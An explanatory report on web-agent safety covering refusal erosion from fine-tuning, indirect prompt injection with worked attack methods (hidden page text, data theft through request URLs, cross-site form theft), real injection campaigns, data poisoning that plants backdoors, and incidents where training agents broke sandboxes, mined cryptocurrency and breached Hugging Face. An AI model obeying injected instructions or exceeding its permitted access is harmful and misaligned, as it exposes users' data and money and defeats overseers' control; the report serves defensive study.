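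Someone who receives a model that has already lost some of its refusals can try to restore them by editing its weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction from the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned one. They limit the change to the parts of the weight matrices' output that are most active on harmful text. On harmful financial requests, the attack success rate against a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned for finance fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. Across five models, refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The gains were uneven, and one type of automated attack still succeeded 43% of the time against a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for law. The team tested medical, legal and financial models, so it is unclear how well the edit would work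 on a web agent.

Safety training can also make an agent worse at using tools. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's score on a test of multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. An earlier evaluation of the same safety data had found little loss, but it used easier tasks. The small losses reported for other repairs may also depend on how hard the ordinary tasks were.

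Someone has to apply these repairs. A company that sells fine-tuning can add safety examples to every customer's training run or check the model before the customer uses it. With an open-weight model, whoever trains it has to decide that a repair is worth the effort, and may not know the model needs one, because the training data is harmless and a test of refusals in chat can miss the problem. The search-trained Qwen still refused about as firmly as the original unless something led it to search first.

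## What can web pages do to a model that reads them?

A web page can contain instructions for the AI models that read it, and a model may obey them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can use it to make a web agent send out its user's private data, spend the user's money or act on other websites. The best recent models resist nearly all the injections in their developers' tests, but no developer can guarantee that a model will resist every injection. Commercial products also rely heavily on protective software around the model, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home has to provide their own.

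### How text on a page becomes an instruction

The software around a web agent joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of each page into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Markers usually show where the user's text ends and the page begins, but these are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the page's text as information rather than as orders. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but a language model cannot receive them separately.

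Many injections are harmless. When Google searched the public web for them, it found many pranks, including a page with invisible text asking AI readers to change their tone. Suppose a page like this is about growing tomatoes, and its hidden line asks for answers in the voice of a pirate:

1. The user asks an agent to summarise the page.
2. The software fetches the page and extracts its text. The hidden line doesn't appear on screen, but it is in the page's code, so the software extracts it as well.
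3. The software adds the extracted text to the model's input, after the user's request.
4. The model now has a request for a summary and a request for pirate talk. Instruction tuning taught it to follow requests, and it may fail to distinguish the user's from the page's.
5. The model writes a pirate's summary of how to grow tomatoes. The user can't see the hidden line and has no idea why.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's contributors, as well as its owner, can embed instructions in its pages. A comment under an article could therefore be enough to get instructions in front of a model.

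What an attacker gains depends on the agent's access. If the agent can only read public pages and talk to its user, an injection can spoil its answer, for instance by making the agent recommend a particular shop. If the agent can also read the user's email and send information out, the attacker can steal the email. An agent can send information out without action access by putting private text into the address of a page it requests from the attacker's server, which will record the request. An agent with action access could also buy, post or delete things in the user's name.

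In a prompt injection, a web page contains an instruction and the model carries it out. Pages can also weaken a model's refusals without giving any instructions, or corrupt the data it trains on.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Ordinary browsers protect people from hostile pages. Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, a page from one site can't read or change a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other. A user can therefore have an unsafe site open in one tab and a bank account in the next. But an agent that can read and act on both pages can carry information between them.

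Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how the agents in seven browsers handle this boundary. They ran their tests in January and February 2026, using harmless pages about someone called Alice and the animals she likes.

In the main attack, the user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker's page contains instructions for the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and type the summary into a form. The form submits automatically, and the attacker receives the contents of the other site's page.

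In OpenAI's Atlas in Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate websites, a web page stole text from another page embedded in it. An embedded page could also steal text from the page around it. The second attack is the more realistic threat, because plenty of sites embed adverts, whereas many sites with private data prevent other sites from embedding them while the user is logged in.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also let their agents read embedded pages from other sites and type into forms, so little but the model's own resistance to injection would prevent the same theft there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the complete theft in one other browser but did not find an injection that succeeded in these three. They used only simple injections because they were studying the browsers' design rather than the models' resistance.

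| Agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
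| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the last column may mean either that the software doesn't allow the action or that the model declined to take it. The difference matters because a cleverer injection might change the model's response but can't give the agent an ability the software lacks. Firefox's model received only the main page's text, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. This is safe, but it means Firefox's agent can't fill in forms.

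Claude for Chrome had the most powerful tool of the seven, because it could run its own JavaScript on any page, including embedded ones. An attacker who hijacked it could do almost anything the user could on those sites.

Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals that Alice had mentioned on several separate pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a fake bank website could exploit this by displaying a false phone number, which doesn't require any hidden instructions. The agent might recognise the site as fake at the time, yet give the user that number weeks later.

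Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to the companies more than 60 days before publishing them. Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully, but OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end injection attack. The companies may have changed their products since. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

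### Attacks on the open web

Google's search for prompt injections, published in April 2026, covered an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

Apart from the pranks, many of the real injections were meant to make AI assistants promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI away, and one tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google considered them crude and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. There were probably more injections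 than the search found, because the archive leaves out most social media and the search could miss unusual wording.

By July 2026, more deliberate attacks had appeared. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns the security company found on real websites. In one, the attacker built documentation for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords to rank highly in searches. The attacker used off-screen text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and repeated this in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary meant for search engines, which an agent may trust more than ordinary text.

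Zscaler tested the page on 26 models, using an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit but handled no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that the attack can work, but not that the attacker has earned anything from real agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page's price and may have come from earlier scams.

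The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when they also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that checks a second source may therefore avoid some of these attacks.

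### How small risks add up

A model that resists 99.9% of hostile pages sounds safe, but a busy agent may meet many of them. If each hostile page has a probability $p$ of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ pages succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each hostile page independently has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 such pages succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

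The formula counts only hostile pages. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, an agent would have to read about 10 million pages to find 1,000 hostile ones. A single user's agent might never read that many, but the agents in a popular product could in a day. Attackers can also make agents more likely to read their pages by pushing them up the search results, as the attacker with the fake Python library did.

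The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is a strong one, and published tests that give attackers repeated attempts show how far it can fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt. VentureBeat reports a single-attempt rate of 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares the results after repeated attempts with the formula's predictions from these single-attempt rates.

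| Model | Attempts | Observed success (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0 | 99 |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6 | Nearly 100 |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly overestimates the risk for 100 or more, probably because a model is much more vulnerable in some situations than in others. An attacker who has already failed 50 times has likely picked a situation that the model handles well, so the next 50 attempts are less likely to succeed than the average attempt.

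The formula should work best when the 1,000 pages come from many attackers who use different tricks. If the pages all contain the same hidden text, the model may fall for nearly all of them or for none, and the chance of at least one hijacking could be far below 63%. The expected number of hijackings is one per 1,000 pages in both cases, but with copied text the failures would happen together, and one successful injection could hijack many users' agents at once.

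### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can lower $p$ by fine-tuning a model to treat instructions on a page as information. This is hard because an agent has to follow some of the text it reads, such as a note on a form saying which box to fill in.

Anthropic publishes detailed results, usually for the model both with and without the company's safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an attacker that adapts its methods 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. Improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%.

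Anthropic's later figures come from a test with 129 browser environments and probably stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that, according to the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model without safeguards. The rate was 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

According to The Decoder, the rate had reached zero by July 2026, when no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic lists resistance to injection as the model's largest gain in its agent safety tests. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If those attempts were independent, 2.0% would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, close to the 0.1% used above.

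A model can score zero on this test and still be vulnerable. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 7% of the time. A test also contains only the attacks that its designers thought of or that their attacker could find. The Decoder describes the result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so a builder who connects Opus 5 to a different browser tool may not get the same protection.

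A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Across 200 attempts, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but many succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. In Saban's tests of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the pattern was reversed, and the browser was the safer setting.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat reports that the only section on injection in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. That score doesn't measure how often a hostile web page can hijack the model, and a model is likely to do better on known attacks than on new ones.

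Neither OpenAI nor Google expects training to end prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve it. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team, says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

### What an outsider's fine-tuning may change

Resistance to prompt injection, like refusal, is learned behavior stored in the model's weights, so later training could weaken it. Experiments showing that search and browser training weakens refusals are only indirect evidence of this, because they measured how models respond to harmful requests from users. A model could keep refusing to help with fraud and still follow hidden instructions on a web page, or the reverse.

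Fine-tuning a model to search may weaken its resistance to injections. Training such as Search-R1's rewards a model for using the text it retrieves well. If none of that text contains an injection, the model never loses reward for obeying one, just as Yang and colleagues' models never lost reward for copying a harmful request into a search query. But quiz questions rarely give a model a reason to follow orders in a retrieved passage, so the training may leave its resistance largely intact. An outsider can check by running the same injection test before and after fine-tuning. If resistance has dropped, they could add pages containing injections to the training and reward the model for ignoring those instructions.

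A more certain problem for anyone running an open-weight model is that it lacks a company's safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 60 times as often without safeguards as with them.

Zscaler's test allows a small comparison between open-weight and hosted models. Of the four models that paid, two were open-weight Llama models from 2024 and two were hosted Google models, including the much newer Gemini 3 Flash. A model's age and its developer's training may therefore matter more than whether its weights are public.

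### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Because no model resists every injection, builders also try to limit the damage from a successful one. A common method is to have the agent ask the user for approval before it sends, buys or deletes anything. Such requests stopped many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injections. But earlier computer security research found that people don't reliably notice warnings, and that frequent requests tire them until they approve without reading.

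A confirmation step is also useless if the agent can complete it. Many websites show a consent page before giving another service access to a user's account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tests agents on tasks that only require reading and shows that injected text can lead them to open such a page and grant access the user never mentioned. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest reserving some sensitive actions for a part of the browser that only a person can operate.

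Builders can also restrict which sites the agent can reach. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google limits Chrome's agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear, however, how the browser determines which sites are related and whether a hostile page could influence the result. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, so that an agent working on one site can't freely carry data to another.

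Tight restrictions also block legitimate work. A user who asks an agent to copy a flight time from an email into a calendar wants it to move data between sites. This looks much like data theft, and an attacker can make the theft look more like the ordinary task. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an analysis of rules about which flows of information are appropriate, which found that rules strict enough to stop the attack also stop some legitimate flows.

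Separate accounts are a simpler precaution. Trail of Bits warns that a hijacked agent can expose any data or service that the user's browser can reach. An agent in its own browser profile, with no saved passwords and no access to the user's main email, has much less to expose. In Atlas's Agent Mode, for example, the agent saw personalised pages only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. However, an agent can't answer email that it can't access. A prepaid card with a low limit would cap an agent's losses, but it would not have stopped a $3 payment for a fake licence key.

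Separation also has to cover the agent's memory. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reported in July 2026 that instructions planted in an agent's memory files could hijack later sessions as well as the current one. Clearing the memory between tasks would remove the planted instructions, but it would also erase the user's preferences.

Safeguards can also create weak points. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic included this behaviour in its injection tests for the September 2026 system card. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in these tests was against Opus 4.8. The safeguards against hacking also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points on tasks unrelated to hacking.

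## What can go wrong while a model is trained on the live web?

A model that trains on the live web can affect other people's sites before testing is finished, and the pages it visits can affect what it learns. When OpenAI trained WebGPT this way in 2021, these dangers were hypothetical. Since then, two developers have reported agents that reached outside networks without permission during training or testing. Researchers have also shown in experiments that hostile pages can plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training data.

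### The dispute over WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues gave editing Wikipedia as an example of the risk. People judged WebGPT's answers partly by whether the references supported them. If the model could fill in forms, it could edit an article to agree with its answer and then cite the article. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, reinforcement learning would probably make the model do it more often once it happened to try it, because it would earn a high score.

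WebGPT couldn't do this with its read access, and its developers thought it was far too weak to turn that into wider access. They argued that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence developers should have to give that web access is safe, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it exploits its access.

Critics objected in online discussions in 2021 and 2022, and one pointed out that many sites ignore the technical standard that fetching a page should change nothing. Browsers became more cautious about fetching links in advance partly because these fetches had logged users out or deleted their files. However, accidents like these usually require a logged-in user, and WebGPT could not log in.

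One critic objected more broadly to where the research would lead. The critic agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky, but described the project as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". Such training would reward models for acting independently where their mistakes could be permanent and hard to supervise. The critic expected others to copy the method, and wanted much stronger safeguards and a clear statement that such research should soon stop.

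Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead developers, took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that models need less access to do harm as they improve, so only very tight restrictions would help, and these would impose "large costs on research that are hard to justify". He added that early work with live access would reveal problems while the stakes were low. He did see a "bright line" at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. The critic replied to his first argument that if a little access is enough to do harm, developers should restrict access more.

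Paul Christiano, one of two people the WebGPT paper thanks for suggesting the project, argued that keeping a model offline does more harm than good. The developer then needs a more intelligent model to get the same useful work, and he considered greater intelligence the larger danger. He called web access "really weaksauce" compared with the other opportunities an AI needs to be useful, and thought that a model able to cause serious harm online could very likely do so offline too.

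They also disagreed about the size of the risk, though neither based their figure on a measurement. Christiano said his view would be very different if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. The critic guessed 1%, partly because the project was using 4 to 5% of the company's research staff. Christiano answered that training smarter models and releasing them to the public accounted for nearly all the direct risk.

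The critic was right that others would copy the method, and most of the recent research agents use it. WebGPT may not have set the precedent, though. Six months earlier, Facebook had released a model that could get search results but could not follow links. WebGPT's strongest version also did not use reinforcement learning.

### Agents that reached the network without permission

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work that its developers built from an open-weight Qwen3 model. During reinforcement learning, the agent ran code in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

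The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The agent had used code to open a connection to an outside computer and to mine cryptocurrency on the team's processors. Neither action was part of any task or needed to complete one.

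The ROME team concluded that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour spontaneously. Their evidence clearly shows that the agent started the traffic, but less clearly why. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't obviously help with a programming task, and the team's account does not show that these episodes earned higher rewards than others. In response to the incident, the team built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job in which the agent has an incentive to change protected system files. They then trained the model on examples of completing these tasks safely.

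A larger incident at OpenAI is better evidence that training can reinforce this kind of behaviour. In May and June 2026, the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks allowed neither internet access nor communication between agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions by exploiting flaws in an internal service that could go online to fetch software packages. They used the same service to post messages telling one another how to get online.

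In July, agents running mainly on one of these models got online again during a test of hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) had given the models no direct internet access for this test, but to measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that protect its public products.

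When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents were increasingly searching for hidden files, inspecting network settings and probing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which closely resembles what Nakano and colleagues had predicted. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what the model did in the July test. Another likely cause was that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

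OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until July 20, eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

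These events support the critics' view that training can teach a model to cause unwanted side effects. But a rule against training on the live web would not have prevented either incident, since neither developer had intended to give its agents open internet access. The events also support Hilton's argument that only very tight restrictions help with capable models.

Other safeguards might have done more. OpenAI later built a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

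Tighter isolation was burdensome, as Hilton and Christiano had expected. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Someone who fine-tunes a small model to search the web has much less reason to worry about its hacking skill. But they may have nobody monitoring the network. ROME's developers learned of their problem only because a cloud provider's firewall reported it.

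### How a web page can plant hidden behaviour

Live pages can also change the model itself. Human demonstrations of browsing are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong teacher model browse and then fine-tune a smaller student model on the recordings. If hidden instructions on a page hijack the teacher, the student is trained on that recording as if it showed good browsing. The student may then learn a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a specific piece of text (the trigger) appears.

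Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. They let agents based on Llama 3.1 70B explore the sites, and hid instructions in some pages to send private information to an outside server. A second copy of the model inferred the agent's goal from each recording of its browsing, and a third discarded recordings that made little sense. After these two steps, 1,242 of about 54,000 recorded examples (2.3%) still contained a successful hijacking.

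The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the recordings. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 0.6% to 16.3%, so the data looked good. But when the same hidden text appeared on a page, the model leaked information in about 92% of tasks, up from 41% before fine-tuning. In a second experiment, with customer-service tools instead of websites, 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 raised the rate from 17% to 100%.

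Some of that increase may come from ordinary browsing practice rather than the poisoning. A model that can barely operate a website may fail to carry out an injected instruction, and practice would help it succeed. Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuned web agents completed more harmful tasks for a similar reason.

The team added poisoned examples directly to the training data and found that a backdoor needs few of them. In the customer-service setting, 40 examples had no effect and 80 produced leaks in 1% of tasks, but 100 produced leaks in 97%. In the web setting, the backdoor began to work at 225 examples and worked 99% of the time at 454, which was 1% of the data. Because of the jump between 80 and 100, a developer can't assume that halving the number of poisoned examples will halve the risk.

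Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a heavily poisoned web agent on a clean version of the same data, and the trigger still worked every time. They also trained a poisoned customer-service agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for completing clean tasks. After three rounds, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model never lost reward for responding to it.

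If someone downloads an open-weight model from an unfamiliar source and trains it to search, a backdoor already in the weights may survive the training. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites earlier studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later training. It adds that records of where a model or data set came from improve transparency but do not show that the model behaves safely.

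Boisvert and colleagues tried four safety models that screen text for harmful content, and all four missed many of the poisoned web examples. The best one caught 69% and raised no false alarms on clean examples, while two caught none. Even with the best filter, more than 370 poisoned examples would remain, enough for the backdoor to begin working but fewer than the 454 that made it almost certain to work. A different tool, which checks for unusual changes in a model's weights, detected every attack but also flagged every harmless web task as suspicious.

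The web experiment used a teacher from 2024, and a newer model that resists injections better would probably be hijacked less often. An attacker would also need to control pages that the teacher visits often enough, and the trigger would have to appear again once the student is in use. However, Qwen2.5 students with 14 and 32 billion parameters learned the customer-service backdoor as reliably as the 7-billion-parameter one.

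### Live, recorded and simulated websites

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training on saved or imitation pages. The table compares the three options.

| Training environment | Safety | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | The model can affect real sites, and strangers can change what it reads | Little to build, but slow and hard to repeat | Highest, with current pages |
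| Recorded pages or browsing | The model can't affect the recorded sites, but the data may already contain poison | Cheap to reuse once someone has collected it | Real pages, but out of date and limited to what someone saved |
| Simulated sites | Mistakes harm nobody, and the developer controls the pages | Expensive to build, then easy to reset and repeat | Depends on how closely the sites resemble real ones |

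Live training is unpredictable as well as risky. The same search may return different pages on different days, so an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's choices. Nakano and colleagues suggested that this helps explain why best-of-n sampling worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT. With many attempts, the model could visit more sites and the software could evaluate the results afterwards.

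Live sites can also slow training. *Let It Flow* cites earlier findings that generating a model's attempts accounts for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning, and that waiting for the environment to respond can take more than 15% of training time. A saved copy of the web can respond immediately and return the same results each time.

Training on recorded data protects other people's sites, but if an agent collects that data on the live web, it may still cause side effects or encounter hostile pages. A developer can at least inspect the recordings before any model learns from them. Recordings limit what a model can practise, because it can't see the result of a choice that nobody recorded. Even so, stored data was enough to train OffSeeker's agent.

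Simulated sites are most useful for teaching a model to take actions. ROME's developers built an imitation shop from real product catalogues, where the agent could search, compare products and place orders. Their software could automatically check whether the agent had bought the right item, and other language models played the customers. An agent can practise buying without spending anyone's money, so the training doesn't cross Hilton's bright line.

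Skills learned on simulated sites may not transfer fully to real ones. GPT-4o completed far fewer of Chiang and colleagues' tasks on real sites than on simulated ones. As a compromise, a developer can train mostly on a stored snapshot and then switch to live search. One of the search agents described earlier was trained this way.

Simulated pages also don't isolate the computer that runs the agent. ROME reached outside networks by running code, which an imitation shop doesn't prevent. A model like Search-R1 can't reach the internet this way, because its only tool searches a stored copy of Wikipedia. This is probably the safest arrangement for someone who only wants to teach a small model to search, provided they trust the stored pages.

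## Why may the same model be riskier, or safer, a year after release?

A released model can become riskier because people retrain it, connect it to more tools or find new ways to attack it. It can also become safer as website owners fix weaknesses in their sites and developers add safeguards. Once better models are available, an attacker gains little by using the old one. A developer can reverse some of these changes if it hosts the model itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

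### Who makes each change

| What changes | Who changes it | Can the developer undo it for a hosted model? | Can the developer undo it for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, customers of its fine-tuning service, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Yes | No |
| Scaffold and tools | The developer and outside builders | Partly. It can remove its own tools and cut off a builder | No |
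| Sites and accounts the model can reach | Users, builders and site owners | Partly. It can block sites in its own products | No |
| Attackers' methods | Criminals and security researchers | No, but it can update the model and its filters in response | No, and it can't update existing copies |
| Defences | The developer, whoever runs the model, and site owners | Yes, for its own safeguards | No. Whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep |
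| Other models on offer | Competing developers | No | No |

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosts, because outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI can't take back. OpenAI could stop offering the download, but everyone who already has a copy could still use it and pass it on.

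Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Several people in different countries may modify a model in turn, which makes it hard to work out who is responsible for any harm. But open weights also help safety research. For example, outside researchers could study DeepSeek R1, which was close to the best models of its time, because its weights were public.

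A model with web access can gain or lose useful information even if nobody changes the model or its software. If someone publishes a description of a software flaw, a model with a search tool may find it the same day. Once the owners of the affected systems install a fix, the description is much less useful to an attacker.

### GPT-4 and its browser

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. According to the card, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the model ineffective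 at replicating itself.

However, ARC had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. The released version could take in more text and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

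Another of OpenAI's testers did examine web access, giving GPT-4 a web search, a search of scientific papers, a molecule database, and tools for planning chemical syntheses and checking whether a compound was on sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that the tester could buy. OpenAI warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. It recommended testing powerful models in the context where people will use them, including their tools.

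Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a browser that could only read web pages. Other plugins could take actions for a user, such as ordering food. The first partners included Instacart, a grocery service, and Zapier, which links many online services.

OpenAI and outside testers had examined the plugins separately. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injections, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse information. In response, OpenAI restricted the plugins and began with a small group of users. However, its announcement did not include a measurement of how much the plugins added to the model's abilities. This could not be inferred from ARC's result either, because ARC had tested earlier versions of GPT-4 with simpler tools.

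People were soon using a version of GPT-4 with different weights and tools from the one ARC had tested. None of this shows that browsing made GPT-4 much more dangerous.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's browsing feature more widely in May 2023, according to the company's statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023). It disabled the feature in early July because ChatGPT could reproduce the full text of a page when a user asked for it, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023) reports. OpenAI wanted to treat the owners of that content fairly.

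Browsing returned in late September. OpenAI said the browser now followed robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. OpenAI had already said this in its March announcement, so it is unclear how much the company changed.

OpenAI could switch off only its own browser. Fortune (2023) notes that users had other ways to connect GPT models to the current web, such as third-party extensions and Microsoft's Bing Chat. A host can also withdraw a model completely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the date when other companies' software would lose access to the original GPT-4, three years after its release.

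### Qwen2.5-72B after 14 months

In September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. Two teams later trained web agents, almost certainly starting from this model. By November 2025, its score on BrowseComp, the set of hard search questions described earlier, had risen from almost zero to nearly 50%.

Another team at Alibaba built the first agent. In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) tested the original model without web access, and it answered 0.6% of the questions. They then trained it to imitate just over 2,000 browsing transcripts and ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting agent answered 12.0%.

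MiroMind's *MiroThinker* (2025) describes the second agent and says that the company built its models on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Only Qwen2.5 came in a 72-billion-parameter version, so MiroMind's 72-billion-parameter agent almost certainly started from Qwen2.5-72B. The agent answered 47.1% of the questions.

The table also includes two newer systems for comparison, from *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Their scores don't show further progress by Qwen2.5-72B, because Qwen-UI-Agent is a different, smaller model and MiroThinker-H1 may have a different base model. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

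| Date | System | Relation to Qwen2.5-72B | BrowseComp | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B without web access | The original model, which Li and colleagues tested in 2025 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| July 2025 | WebSailor-72B | Trained from it | 12.0 | 30.1 |
| November 2025 | MiroThinker 72B | Almost certainly trained from it | 47.1 | 55.6 |
| March 2026 | MiroThinker-H1 | Later system from MiroMind | 88.2 | 84.4 |
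| July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | Newer, smaller model | 64.1 | 75.0 |

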